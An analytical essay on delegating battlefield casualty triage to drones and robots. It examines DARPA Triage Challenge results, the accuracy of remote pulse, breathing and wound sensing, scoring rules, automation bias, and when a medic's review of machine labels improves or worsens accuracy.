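Gharst and Tulio (2026), writing for the US Army War College, propose swarms of drones that hover over a battlefield while a program monitors blood loss, pulse, temperature and breathing. Teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft would then take help to the most critically injured first. People would still apply the tourniquets, but the program's findings would in effect determine where those people went. Gharst and Tulio report no trial of such a swarm.

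They also want several kinds of evacuation drone, some carrying a medical team and others only the patient, that could skip the smaller hospital in between and fly straight to a large one. *Unmanned aerial vehicles and pre-hospital emergency medicine*, a review, cites research in which many military casualties needed no critical treatment during evacuation and so might travel unattended.

But somebody has to work out which casualties those are. Near Dobropillia in autumn 2026, a wounded Ukrainian needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a robot could carry him 14 km to safer ground (Vivdych, 2026, *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot*). If his rescuers had loaded him first, he might have died on the way. Judging whether a casualty is fit to travel alone is therefore separate from judging how urgent the case is, and the most urgent casualties may be the least fit to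 travel. Nichols's list of unsettled questions includes when unsupervised transport is appropriate and how a robot would find and load a casualty by itself.

### Delegating some tasks but not others

One compromise is to delegate by task, giving the machine the work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. It could search for casualties, since a false detection only means that somebody has to look again, and it could monitor casualties for deterioration. Medics would still decide whether to label a casualty expectant (unlikely to survive), because they may never come back to correct a wrong label.

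Raising one casualty's priority in a queue lowers the priority of others. An engineer might let the software move casualties up but never down, hoping to rule out the worst mistakes, but moving casualty 9 to the front still pushes eight other people back, even though the software has relabelled none of them.

Letting only humans apply the expectant label can also keep treatment from people who might live. Suppose two of the six immediate casualties are beyond help, and there is blood for four. A medic who recognised the two could give blood to all four who might live. Software that can't use the label or otherwise tell the six apart would on average give blood to only 2.7 of those four (4 × 4/6). The ban is still reasonable while remote assessment is unproven, since a machine that wrongly labelled people expectant could easily do worse. It becomes harder to justify as the machine's predictions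 improve and the medic gets harder to reach.

### Deciding only when the link is lost

The other compromise is to delegate by circumstance. A medic decides while the link works, and the machine takes over only if it fails. This answers the jamming argument directly and leaves human control in place the rest of the time. It also requires someone to settle in advance most of what a medic would have decided on the spot. For the 30-casualty field, the orders might run like this:

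- Treat the link as lost after two minutes of silence on every channel. A medic who is connected but doesn't answer is busy, so wait.
- Two vehicle places and one bag of blood remain at 14:10. After 15:00, treat both figures as unknown.
- The medic has already seen casualties 1 to 11. Keep their labels unless one of them gets measurably worse.
- Put the worst wounded first, even if others could return to duty sooner.
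- Drop tourniquets and speak to casualties as needed. Don't drop the blood, and don't label anyone expectant.
- When the link returns, report every action and stop deciding.

The order about the worst wounded cannot be set at the factory. Turek warned that "one-size-fits-all risk values" would fail because combat changes quickly and commanders want different things in different situations. Somebody must therefore load the priorities before each mission, and they can be out of date an hour later. Routes also go out of date. The "Lava" robot relied on a laser scan of its road, and Shtrul describes glide bombs that leave craters five metres deep.

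An enemy who can jam the link can also choose when the machine takes charge, which makes the takeover rule a vulnerability. Jamming that cuts off the medic may also cut off the evacuation vehicle, so the drone could rank all 30 casualties perfectly and have no way to send anyone to them. It might be able to act only with its own equipment, such as by dropping a tourniquet or telling a casualty where to crawl. Several independent channels would help, and Ukrainian units are already combining satellite, mobile-phone and mesh networks, though The Strategist notes that the extra equipment adds significantly to the cost.

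When Ukrainian crews expect trouble with the link to a ground robot, they move the robot into cover. Waiting there does little harm if the robot is empty, but if it is carrying a bleeding soldier, someone needs to have decided beforehand how long it should wait.

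## How well machines assess casualties from a distance

Any plan to delegate triage decisions to a machine, whether task by task or only when the link fails, depends on how accurately the machine can assess people it can't touch. A system built at the University of Pennsylvania is a useful example because its builders reported what failed as well as what worked. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways for the system's ground robots to take each measurement after a drone has found the casualties.

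### Finding people and counting them once

The drone searches with a colour camera by day and a thermal camera by night. Versions of YOLOv8, a program that draws boxes around objects in an image, look for people in both kinds of image. Each thermal pixel can take 16,384 values, but YOLOv8 accepts only 256, so the software first compresses the range and sharpens the contrast.

The software turns a box into a position by tracing a line from the camera through the middle of the box to the ground. It treats the ground as flat, so it would put the pin in the wrong place for someone on a steep bank or an upper floor.

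The drone passes over the same people several times, so the software has to work out which detections are of the same person. It counts any detection within 2 metres of a casualty it has already recorded as that person, and anything farther away as somebody new. This rule can count two people lying close together as one, or a crawling soldier twice. Hughes and colleagues give no miss rate for this step.

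### Taking a pulse from skin colour

A camera can read a pulse from skin colour because haemoglobin absorbs green light well, so each heartbeat darkens the skin very slightly in the green part of the picture. RoboScout's robot dogs film the face for this, but the Pennsylvania team looked for any bare skin, since a casualty's face may be hidden. With some variation between teams, the method works like this:

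1. Film the casualty for about ten seconds, which gives 300 frames.
2. Crop each frame to the person and keep only the pixels whose colour falls within a range defined as skin.
3. Reduce those pixels to one number per frame, which gives a series of 300 numbers.
4. Filter out changes too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat.
5. Convert the series into a spectrum of frequencies and find the highest peak.

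A peak at *f* cycles a second means a pulse of 60 × *f* beats a minute, so 2 cycles a second is 120 beats a minute. Ten seconds of video can only separate frequencies that are at least about 0.1 cycles a second apart (1 divided by the 10 seconds), or 6 beats a minute. A longer recording would give a sharper peak, but the casualty would have more time to move and spoil it.

The Pennsylvania version often took about 45 seconds to run, most of the 60 seconds a medic gets for a whole assessment. It frequently failed without a clear view of skin, and the team decided not to use it in the contest.

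The team also tried a ready-made neural network trained mostly on videos of faces. Its readings looked reasonable compared with those from a chest strap, and the team used it in the 2024 contest. Further analysis suggested that it tended to report 72 to 78 beats a minute regardless of the true rate. This error is easy to miss in tests on healthy volunteers, because many have a resting pulse in the seventies. A soldier whose heart is racing at 130 because he is bleeding would get the same reading.

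For 2025 the team switched to a radar that measures tiny movements of the chest. It works in the dark and doesn't need bare skin, but any larger movement masks the heartbeat, so the robot plays a request to keep still through a loudspeaker. A casualty who is in severe pain, deafened by a blast or unable to understand the language may not keep still. The software also looks for a heartbeat between 60 and 180 beats a minute, so a very fit soldier with a resting pulse of 50 would fall outside its range.

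### Measuring breathing

Breathing is easier to detect than a heartbeat because it moves the chest farther and more slowly. The same radar filters for movement at roughly 0.1 to 0.5 cycles a second, or 6 to 30 breaths a minute. If the filter cuts off sharply at the upper limit, the radar could miss a casualty gasping at 36 breaths a minute, who may need help urgently. A simpler radar that the team used in 2024 worked only from the front of the chest.

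A thermal camera can also measure breathing, because exhaled air changes the temperature around the nostrils. Hughes and colleagues found roughly 90 per cent agreement with a chest-worn sensor when the breath and skin differed from the surrounding air by at least 5°F (about 3°C). The method fails when the air is close to body temperature or the casualty's face is turned away. In 2025 the team used the thermal reading when it could get one, and the radar reading otherwise.

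An event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures, came within 4 breaths a minute of the true breathing rate when people kept still. That might not meet DARPA's margin of 3, and even twitching could make the camera fail.

### Finding wounds and testing alertness

The team compared three ways of finding injuries in pictures. The first used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether the casualty had a head injury. The second used an image classifier trained on labelled pictures of casualties. The third used an object detector to search for "wound", "blood" or "amputation", then matched anything it found to the nearest part of an estimated skeleton.

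The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, on the team's own test pictures.

| Finding | Vision-language model | Image classifier | Object detector and skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 47.8 | 50.5 | 43.9 |
| Alertness from the eyes | 80.6 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| Head injury | 79.1 | 69.1 | 83.5 |
| Torso injury | 74.6 | 52.1 | 62.6 |
| Arm injury | 68.7 | 55.3 | 54.0 |
| Leg injury | 64.2 | 35.6 | 48.2 |

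Severe bleeding matters most in the first few minutes, but none of the methods detected it clearly better than chance. The team chose the image classifier for bleeding because it had the highest score, but a lead of less than three points means little in a small test. Every percentage for the vision-language model is a whole number of 67ths (32/67 is 47.8 per cent), so its test probably used 67 cases or a multiple of that. With 67 cases, its true accuracy on bleeding could plausibly be between 36 and 60 per cent. The figures also don't separate missed bleeds from false alarms.

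The robots photograph each casualty from two angles, and the vision-language model reports an injury if it detects one in either picture. Suppose that, from a single picture, the model detects 60 per cent of wounds and wrongly reports an injury in 10 per cent of uninjured people. If its errors on the two pictures were independent, using both would raise detection to 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²) and false alarms to 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). An extra picture therefore helps most when false alarms do little harm.

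To test alertness, the robot plays instructions and records the reply. One program transcribes the speech, and the vision-language model assesses whether it is coherent and whether the casualty mentions an injury. Another program detects movement by comparing the positions of the casualty's joints in three frames. With so few frames, it can easily miss someone who moves only now and then.

### Combining the findings

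The machine then has to turn these findings into a category. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) set five for the first pass:

- urgent because of bleeding, needing treatment within five minutes
- urgent because of an airway or breathing problem, needing treatment within ten minutes
- nonurgent and able to walk
- nonurgent and unable to walk
- deceased

Morty, RoboScout's software for evacuation priority, draws on statistics from real trauma cases, according to Infobae. Bayes' rule is one standard way to use such statistics. In the 30-casualty field, six people need immediate care, so the odds that any one casualty is urgent start at 6 to 24, or 1 to 4. If a fast pulse is three times as common among urgent casualties as among the others, finding one raises the odds to 3 to 4. If failing to answer the loudspeaker is four times as common among urgent casualties, the odds for someone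 who has a fast pulse and also doesn't answer rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

Multiplying like this works only if each finding adds separate evidence. A soldier who has just sprinted for cover may have a fast pulse and be too breathless to answer. The software would count these two effects of the sprint as separate signs of injury and greatly overestimate the probability that he was badly hurt.

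### The contests of 2024 and 2025

DARPA's contest allows a comparison between teams. In 2024, eleven teams ran their machines through plane crash, convoy ambush and battlefield scenarios. DARPA's *Challenge Event 1* gives a time limit of 20 to 30 minutes and a minimum distance of one metre from each casualty. Teams didn't have to report where the casualties were. According to the University of Maryland, they worked in daylight, with markers showing the type of casualty.

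In 2025 they faced a crashed C-130 transport aircraft and a night ambush, without the markers. The table combines results from DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* for the six highest-scoring teams of 2025. PRONTO is the University of Pennsylvania's team. The 2024 figure is the average of each team's two best runs, while the 2025 total is the sum of both runs, so the two years aren't comparable.

| Team | 2024 score | C-130 crash, 2025 | Night ambush, 2025 | 2025 total |
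|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 92.5 | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 73.0 | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 84.0 | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 30.5 | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 40.5 | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 62.0 | 176 | 181 | 357 |

DART, the Drone-Assisted Rapid Triage team from the research organisation Battelle, came first in both years. Infobae reports that the team used only drones, so good results in this contest didn't require a ground robot beside every casualty. Many of the other teams were unreliable, and six of the eleven teams in 2024 scored zero on at least two of their three runs.

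DART's score fell by 64 per cent between the C-130 course and the night ambush, PRONTO's by half and RoboScout's by more than a third. Darkness affected the machines. The Pennsylvania team, for example, had to give up the neural network that measured a pulse from ten seconds of video. But the falls can't be attributed to darkness alone, because the courses also differed in layout and obstacles, and four teams scored higher at night, including Coordinated Robotics, which had the best night score.

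Under DARPA's published scoring rule for 2025, a complete first report on one casualty was worth up to 25 points. A correct location earned 5 points. Teams earned 4 points each for correctly assessing severe bleeding and respiratory distress, and lost 2 for each one they got wrong. Each of the four wound fields added 1 point if correct and subtracted 1 if wrong, and each of the three alertness fields added or subtracted 2. A pulse within 5 beats of the true rate earned 1 point, as did a breathing rate within 3 breaths. A separate "golden window" bonus listed these margins the other way round, as 3 beats and 5 breaths. Teams could also earn points for reporting casualties early and for noticing changes in their condition.

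This rule rewarded some answers that would be useless to a medic. A machine that tossed a coin to decide whether each casualty was bleeding severely would average 1 point per casualty (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2). If a fifth of the casualties were bleeding severely, a machine that always answered "absent" would average 2.8 points per casualty (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2) without finding any of them. The leading teams presumably did much better than that, but their totals don't show how many severe bleeds they found.

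### The four component tests of November 2026

The 2026 final tested the main skills one at a time. The software had to find and assess casualties by itself. Operators weren't allowed to take photographs for it, mark a casualty on an image or confirm a label. But in every test except the search, a person could carry the sensors around the course, so a team could win a prize for automated assessment without a machine that could move by itself.

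| Test | What the software had to report | Minimum for a prize | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and locate | Each casualty's position, within 15 minutes | 60% of casualties | DART |
| Rapid triage | One of the five categories, within 5 minutes | 60% correct | DART |
| Trauma assessment | Injuries, alertness and evacuation priority | 60% of evacuation priorities correct | DART |
| Accurate vitals | Pulse and breathing rate | Both correct for at least three casualties | RoboScout |

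The search test also required machines to navigate by themselves at least 60 per cent of the time. If DARPA applied its own minimums, DART put at least 60 per cent of casualties in the right category to win its prize. At exactly 60 per cent, 12 of the 30 casualties on the field would have had the wrong label. DART may have done far better, but DARPA lists the winners and their prizes without each team's scores.

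Team scores would also need careful reading. In the search and rapid triage tests, the scoring program counted correct reports every five seconds, subtracted half a point for each false one, averaged the result over the run and divided it by the number of casualties. A machine that found 24 of 30 people at a steady pace over the whole run, with no false alarms, would average 12 correct reports. It would score 40 out of 100, despite having found 80 per cent of the casualties by the end.

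The trauma test gave equal weight to injuries, alertness and evacuation priority. For each part, the score was the number of correct answers divided by the total of correct, wrong and missing answers. A machine that identified eight injuries, missed two and reported two that didn't exist would score 67 per cent for injuries (8/12). The scoring was lenient in places, counting a left arm mistaken for a right one as correct and treating open wounds, closed wounds and burns as the same thing.

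DART won three of these tests, but RoboScout took the grand prize, which depended on how well machines and medics worked together.

### Actors, manikins and warm fake blood

All the casualties in these contests were simulated. At the 2026 final, about 500 trained volunteers, chosen from some 8,000 applicants, played the wounded. Organisers warmed the fake blood so that it would cool on the ground as real blood does. Some teams also practise on manikins. Tucker describes two at RoboScout's rehearsal that could hold a conversation and appeared to breathe, bleed and have a pulse.

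Actors can imitate the look of a wound and some of its effects, such as fast breathing, slurred speech or lying still, but they can't go into shock. When volunteers in tests have a high pulse, it comes from exercise or excitement, and their skin still has a good blood supply. A soldier who has lost a lot of blood may also have a high pulse, but his body diverts blood from the skin to protect the vital organs. This probably weakens the colour change that the camera uses to read a pulse. A camera that reads an actor's pulse well could therefore be least accurate for the casualties who most need help.

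The software may also learn to recognise makeup, because the Pennsylvania team's second-year pictures of about 500 "victims" all show manikins or volunteers in makeup. Infobae reports that RoboScout trained its models on more than 4,000 colour images and 1,000 thermal and 3D images. Both collections are small given the variety of wounds, clothing, weather and positions in a war. Hughes and colleagues say they need more data and are considering artificial images to fill some of the gaps. These could help with unusual camera angles, but they would reproduce any mistakes in how the generator depicts wounds.

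The Pennsylvania system uses a vision-language model to check whether each casualty is a manikin, because a manikin without moving parts should have a pulse of zero. This check is useful only in a contest. On a battlefield, the software could mistake a pale, motionless soldier for a manikin and discount a real pulse.

Jeremy Pamplin, who ran the contest for DARPA, has said the teams' models still need checking against data from real trauma patients, because the teams trained them mostly in simulated conditions. UA.News reported his remark in *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, a summary of an Ars Technica report.

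DARPA did use real patients' data in a separate contest, where programs predicted who would need a life-saving treatment. The top-scoring program in 2025 got 25.87 points with extended health records and 25.53 with only vital signs. For that program at least, vital signs seem to have provided most of the useful information. But the trauma patients' vital signs had already been recorded, so the contest did not test whether a robot could measure them through smoke.

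One contest tested remote sensors on uninjured people and the other used records of injured patients, so neither tested remote sensors on real injuries. A more convincing trial would point a triage drone's sensors at patients arriving in a trauma centre and compare the readings with the hospital's monitors and the eventual diagnoses. This would show whether the methods work on injured people, though not under battlefield conditions.

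### What remote sensors miss

Clothing is a more basic obstacle than darkness. A thermal camera can find a soldier at night, but it can't detect a small wound under a jacket and body armour. Dust, blood and camouflage paint can cover the skin that a pulse camera measures. Smoke can hide the whole casualty from an ordinary camera, and DARPA (2025) deliberately combined smoke with darkness and other obstructions.

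Skin tone may also affect how well cameras measure a pulse. The Pennsylvania method first keeps only the colours its designers defined as skin, so a badly chosen range could exclude some people. Melanin also absorbs light travelling to and from the blood, which probably weakens the signal in darker skin. Hughes and colleagues don't break down their errors by skin tone. An army would need those figures before using such a camera to rank casualties, because a consistent error would push the same group down the queue every time. Radar avoids this problem, but movement interferes with its readings.

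Internal bleeding is even harder to detect because there may be no visible blood. A machine has to infer it from changes such as a rising pulse, faster breathing and declining alertness, so repeated measurements should help. At the 2026 final, RoboScout and its medics identified three casualties who at first seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding, according to UA.News. This is encouraging, but the bleeding was simulated.

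Telling an unconscious person from a dead one may be the most dangerous judgement of all. DARPA's rules define a deceased casualty as one with no signs of life, but a remote sensor can only show that it hasn't detected any. An unconscious soldier won't answer the loudspeaker or move his arms, and the sensors may miss his breathing if it is shallow, if he is lying face down in thick clothing, or if the radar is pointing at his side. A recently dead body can still look warm on a thermal camera, so heat doesn't reliably distinguish the two either. "No signs of life detected" would be a more accurate label than "deceased", and it would give a medic a reason to go and check.

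### What the errors mean for 30 casualties

Sensitivity is the share of urgent casualties that a machine flags as urgent. Specificity is the share of non-urgent casualties that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a machine has a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. These hypothetical figures are much better than the Pennsylvania results for severe bleeding.

In the 30-casualty field, the machine flags on average 5.1 of the six urgent casualties (6 × 0.85) and 2.4 of the other 24 (24 × 0.10). Of these 7.5 flags, 32 per cent are wrong (2.4/7.5). That share rises when fewer people are badly hurt. If only two of the 30 needed immediate care, the same machine would flag on average 1.7 of them and 2.8 of the others, so 62 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

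Even with a third of its flags wrong, the machine could help a lot. Take a typical run in which it flags five of the six urgent casualties and two others. A medic who checks the seven flagged people first, at 60 seconds each, finds five urgent casualties within seven minutes. In random order, the medic would find an average of two in the first ten minutes. (Neither figure includes walking or treatment.)

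The casualty the machine missed will, on average, wait longer than he would have without it. In a random order, his average place in the queue would be between 15th and 16th. Now he waits behind the seven flagged people and then for his turn among the remaining 23, which puts him 19th on average. If the machine's errors are independent, there is a 62 per cent chance that it will miss at least one of the six (1 − 0.85⁶).

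A false alarm does much less harm than a miss if it only sends a medic to look. Everyone behind that casualty waits another minute, whereas a miss can leave someone untreated for the whole period in which treatment would have worked. It therefore makes sense to flag people even when they probably aren't urgent. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the machine should flag anyone with more than about a 5 per cent (1 in 21) chance of being urgent. DARPA's 2025 scoring didn't reflect this difference, since it deducted 2 points for either a missed bleed or a falsely reported one.

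The machine can be too cautious. Suppose a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 95 per cent but cut specificity to 70 per cent. The chance of catching all six urgent casualties would rise from 38 to 74 per cent. But the machine would flag about 13 people, and the average urgent casualty among them would wait seven minutes for a check instead of four. The extra three minutes could be fatal for someone with the kind of bleeding that, under DARPA's rules, needs treatment within five minutes.

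The balance changes again if the machine fills a vehicle's six places from the 7.5 people it has flagged, without anyone checking. About four places then go to urgent casualties and two to people who could have waited (6 × 5.1/7.5 ≈ 4.1). Two urgent casualties are left behind. The machine missed one of them, and it flagged the other correctly but gave his place to a false alarm.

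## What a supervising medic adds, and what supervision costs

A medic who checked the list before that vehicle left might put the two urgent casualties back on board. But the medic might also take off someone the machine had rightly chosen, and the vehicle would have to wait during the check. The value of supervision therefore depends on how often medics correct a machine's mistakes, how often they overrule its correct choices, and how long they take. The biggest trial of medics working with triage robots, DARPA's final of November 2026, didn't measure any of these directly.

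### Medics and robots at the 2026 final

DARPA first tested medics and robots together in a 2025 side event with US Army medics and four of the contest's teams. The University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* describes medics following the casualties on a phone while robot dogs called out to the casualties and listened for answers. A year later, DARPA used this format to decide the grand prize. Under DARPA's rules, the top four teams from the component tests each made two runs by day and two by night, and the best two then competed in a single championship run.

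Each semi-final scenario lasted 25 minutes and involved two medics, according to UA.News' *W USA zespół uniwersytecki wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie agencji obronnej*. One was a daytime tornado strike on an open-air market, and the other was an enemy attack on a military base at night. Infobae reports that the market scenario had 54 casualties, trapped in buildings, cellars and cars.

The final rules, which replaced earlier versions, sent the robots in first, kept the medics out for ten minutes, and froze the casualties' simulated condition until the medics entered. The simulated casualties therefore didn't get worse during the robots' head start, as a real casualty who needs treatment within five minutes would. The arrangement is fair if the medics would have spent those ten minutes in an ambulance anyway, which is the use that Tucker (2026) describes, but it overstates the robots' benefit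 if the medics are already at the edge of the field, waiting for a map.

Once inside, two medics had 15 minutes for the market's 54 casualties, so each medic would have had to see one casualty every 33 seconds. They couldn't have examined everyone, so where they went mattered a great deal.

DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the weights for the five parts of the score.

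| Part of the score | Weight | What earned the points |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties treated | 20% | Medics reaching dying casualties in time |
| Rapid location | 25% | Machines reporting correct positions, the earlier the better |
| Rapid triage | 25% | Machines reporting correct first categories, the earlier the better |
| Evacuation priority | 15% | Priorities that matched the casualties' condition in the last five minutes |
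| Evacuation bonus | 15% | Seats on the first vehicles given to top-priority casualties |

Running autonomously at least 60 per cent of the time added a 15-point bonus to a team's score. For example, a team would earn 65 points before the bonus if it reached eight of ten dying casualties, scored 60 per cent for location and 50 per cent for triage, got 70 per cent of the priorities right and filled six of eight seats correctly. The bonus would raise its total to 80.

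Half of the basic marks depended on the machines' reports, and only a fifth on medics reaching people before they died. A team could therefore win without saving the most lives, although Infobae says that DARPA rewarded RoboScout for doing so. DARPA also defined "treated" generously, tracking the medics' positions and counting a casualty as treated if a medic arrived with enough time left to treat him. The score therefore measures whether medics went to the right people, but little of what they did there.

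### What the result compares

RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics without robots found about half. UA.News and Infobae both take these results from a report by Ars Technica, and neither reports how many runs the medics made without robots or how many casualties each group reached in time. Herschbach (2026) quotes Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, as saying the contest had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams.

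The result is good evidence that robots help medics find people. A large advantage is unsurprising when several machines search for ten minutes before two people start running. It's less clear how much the machines' triage labels added, because the medics might have done nearly as well with a map of positions and some photographs. Testing that would require another group of medics who got the map without the labels.

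The result also doesn't show whether the medics were better than a fully autonomous system would have been, because the contest didn't include one. It could hardly have done so, since the rules barred any part of a team's equipment from touching a casualty. Machines working alone would have scored zero for treatment, however well they ranked people.

RoboScout's operators used manual control for almost 40 per cent of each run, but only for navigation, which covers flight planning and pointing the sensors. DARPA's rules separate navigation from triage software. As in the component tests, nobody on the team was allowed to make triage decisions, help the software or confirm its labels.

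DARPA didn't measure even the steering very closely. The clock ran whenever an operator touched the table holding the hand controllers or a supervisor came within four feet of the team's main computer. An operator who took over one robot while four others ran by themselves would apparently have used up the allowance as fast as a crew steering all five.

The bonus gave teams a strong reason to avoid manual control. If ten casualties were due to die during a run, reaching each of them was worth 2 points. Counting treatment alone, a team that expected to reach seven more of them by steering for half the run would have gained 14 points and lost 15. Infobae describes RoboScout's manual control as just under the limit, which suggests that the team was tracking its use. The team may have needed more than 40 per cent but stayed within the limit, or needed less and used the allowance because there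 was no penalty for doing so.

The ban on confirming labels matters more to the question of supervision than the limit on steering. The rules didn't allow a person to review the machine's categories before a medic acted on them, so the final can't show how many wrong labels such a person would catch. Medics could still run past a red pin, and teams could let the medics' updates feed back into the system.

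### At the casualty's side and on a screen

Tucker's account of RoboScout's rehearsal in Virginia shows how a medic can add to the machines' information by undressing a casualty. The machines' map helped the trauma medic James Martin choose where to run, and he went to a manikin called Tammy, who had lost an arm above the wrist. As he cut away her clothes and prepared to apply a tourniquet, blood burst from her upper thigh, and he plugged the wound with a gloved finger. He said afterwards that she wouldn't have survived the groin injury without immediate care.

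A medic who checks the software's work on a tablet has no such advantage, because the medic sees the same pictures as the software, and they don't show a wound under a jacket. On-screen review should therefore work best when the software has misread something visible in the picture, for instance by mistaking a shadow for blood or a sleeping man for a dead one. It should be least useful for the internal bleeding and hidden wounds that remote sensors miss.

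The pictures still matter. Martin called live images from a distance "game-changing", and DARPA required an image with every casualty report. Beyond that, the rules required the medic's screen to show only the casualty's position, whether the case was urgent, and whether there was severe bleeding or respiratory distress. The software didn't have to show how sure it was. Teams had at least an hour beforehand to demonstrate the display to the medics, which is enough time to learn the controls but probably not which kinds of casualty the software gets wrong.

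### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Two experiments in hospital medicine show how strong it can be, although neither involved triage.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

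One proposed remedy is to have the software explain itself with heat maps like ATRACT's. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of explanation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of breathing failure from written cases. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, or about 4 with heat maps. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11 points, or about 9 with heat maps. The heat maps should have revealed that the biased model was relying on the wrong things, but the difference they made was small enough to be chance.

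These clinicians weren't under fire and had no casualty in front of them. A battlefield medic might rely on the machine more than they did because he has no time to check it, or less because he will soon reach the casualty and can see for himself. The second reason doesn't apply to a medic supervising from a bunker. A field trial that includes deliberately wrong labels would help to settle this, but it should count the correct labels that medics reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

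### When a second look helps

Both counts are necessary because review can do harm. Suppose the machine labels a share *a* of casualties correctly. A medic reviews every label, catches and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones, and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the right ones. Accuracy after review is:

*a* − *wa* + *c*(1 − *a*)

The medic lowers accuracy by *wa* when changing correct labels to wrong ones and raises it by *c*(1 − *a*) when correcting wrong labels. Review improves accuracy only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *wa*, that is, if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *w*).

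If a medic catches half of the machine's errors and overturns 5 per cent of its correct labels, his review improves accuracy only when the machine is right less than about 91 per cent of the time (the break-even point, 0.50/0.55). Review raises accuracy from 85 per cent to about 88 per cent, but lowers it from 95 per cent to about 93 per cent. The medic is equally skilled in both cases, but the more accurate machine leaves him fewer errors to catch and more correct labels to overturn.

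The table gives accuracy after review, in per cent, for three hypothetical reviewers.

| Machine alone | Tired medic (*c* = 20%, *w* = 5%) | Average medic (*c* = 50%, *w* = 5%) | Careful medic (*c* = 80%, *w* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65 | 77 | 91 |
| 75 | 76 | 84 | 94 |
| 85 | 84 | 88 | 95 |
| 95 | 91 | 93 | 97 |

When the machine is 60 per cent accurate, which was DARPA's minimum for a prize in rapid triage, even the tired medic helps. The careful one cuts wrong labels on the 30-casualty field from 12 to about three. This is a strong argument for review while machines are inaccurate or their accuracy is unknown. The argument weakens as machines improve, unless reviewers improve too. People also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors.

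The mammography experiment gives a rough idea of what real reviewers might do. Its very experienced radiologists chose the correct grade in 46 per cent of the cases with a wrong suggestion and departed from about 18 per cent of the correct suggestions, which puts the break-even point at 72 per cent. The least experienced chose correctly in 20 per cent of the cases with a wrong suggestion and departed from about 20 per cent of the correct ones, which lowers it to about 49 per cent. Medics would probably overturn a smaller share of correct triage labels, because grading a breast X-ray is a finer judgement than deciding whether someone is bleeding to death, and radiologists disagree about grades even without a machine. Still, on these figures *w* seems to deserve as much attention as *c*, and people who argue for human oversight usually mention only the errors that reviewers catch.

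The formula treats all errors as equal, but in triage they aren't. On the 30-casualty field, the machine with 85 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity misses 0.9 urgent casualties on average and raises 2.4 false alarms. If a miss is again 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 20.4 units (0.9 × 20 + 2.4). An average medic who reviews every label reduces it to about 16.4. If the same medic can add flags but not remove them, misses fall to 0.45 and false alarms rise to about 3.5, for a total of about 12.5 units. The harm is lower because the medic can no longer remove a correct flag. This works only while a flag means that somebody goes to check the casualty. When flags are used to fill a fixed number of vehicle seats, each added flag competes with the others.

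A medic could also review only the labels to which the software gives low confidence scores. At 85 per cent accuracy, the software gets 4.5 of the 30 labels wrong on average. If three of those errors fall among the ten labels with the lowest scores, it gets only 70 per cent of those ten right, compared with 92.5 per cent of the other 20. Review then helps a lot with the ten but does slight harm to the rest. Checking all 30 would leave about 3.5 errors, while checking just the ten would leave about 3.4 and take a third of the time.

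However, this works only if the software can identify which of its labels are uncertain. The University of Pennsylvania's pulse-reading network produced ordinary-looking numbers for people it had misjudged. Such errors would be among the 20 labels that nobody checked. It would therefore be sensible to check some confident labels at random, even though most of these checks would find no errors.

### Forty seconds a case

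Review also takes time. If a medic needs 40 seconds to open a report, look at the pictures, read the findings and decide, reviewing 30 casualties takes 20 minutes. With an average medic and a machine that is right 85 per cent of the time, that review yields about one more correct label than the machine alone (30 × 0.0325).

The same medic could examine 20 people by hand in that time, at 60 seconds each, not counting walking time. He would learn more than he could from the screen, and he could stop any bleeding he found. If he can reach the casualties safely, he should go to the nearest red pin and check whether it's right rather than sit down with a tablet first.

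On-screen review makes much more sense when the medic can't yet do anything else. A medic can complete 15 reviews during a ten-minute ambulance ride, so two medics could in principle check all 30 casualties before arriving. But the reports come in gradually as the robots find people, and some are incomplete. In the Virginia rehearsal, Martin's first patient appeared as a yellow pin with no images.

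The order of review also matters. A medic who starts with the seven people the machine flags in a typical run finishes reviewing them in 4 minutes 40 seconds. That is just within the five minutes in which severe bleeding needs treatment, but only if help sets off as soon as he approves each label. If help waits until he has reviewed all seven, only 20 seconds remain to reach and treat them.

With a medic on the loop, the machine doesn't wait for approval, so it can make decisions faster than the medic can review them. A 20-second veto window is no use to a medic who needs 40 seconds to judge a case. Even with a longer window, a machine that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 20 in ten minutes, and the medic can review only 15 of them. The other five go unreviewed, and the backlog grows for as long as the machine keeps up that pace. The medic can slow the machine down, review a sample,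 or tap "approve" without looking. Approving without looking is the easiest option, but it leaves him open to blame for decisions he had no real chance to stop.

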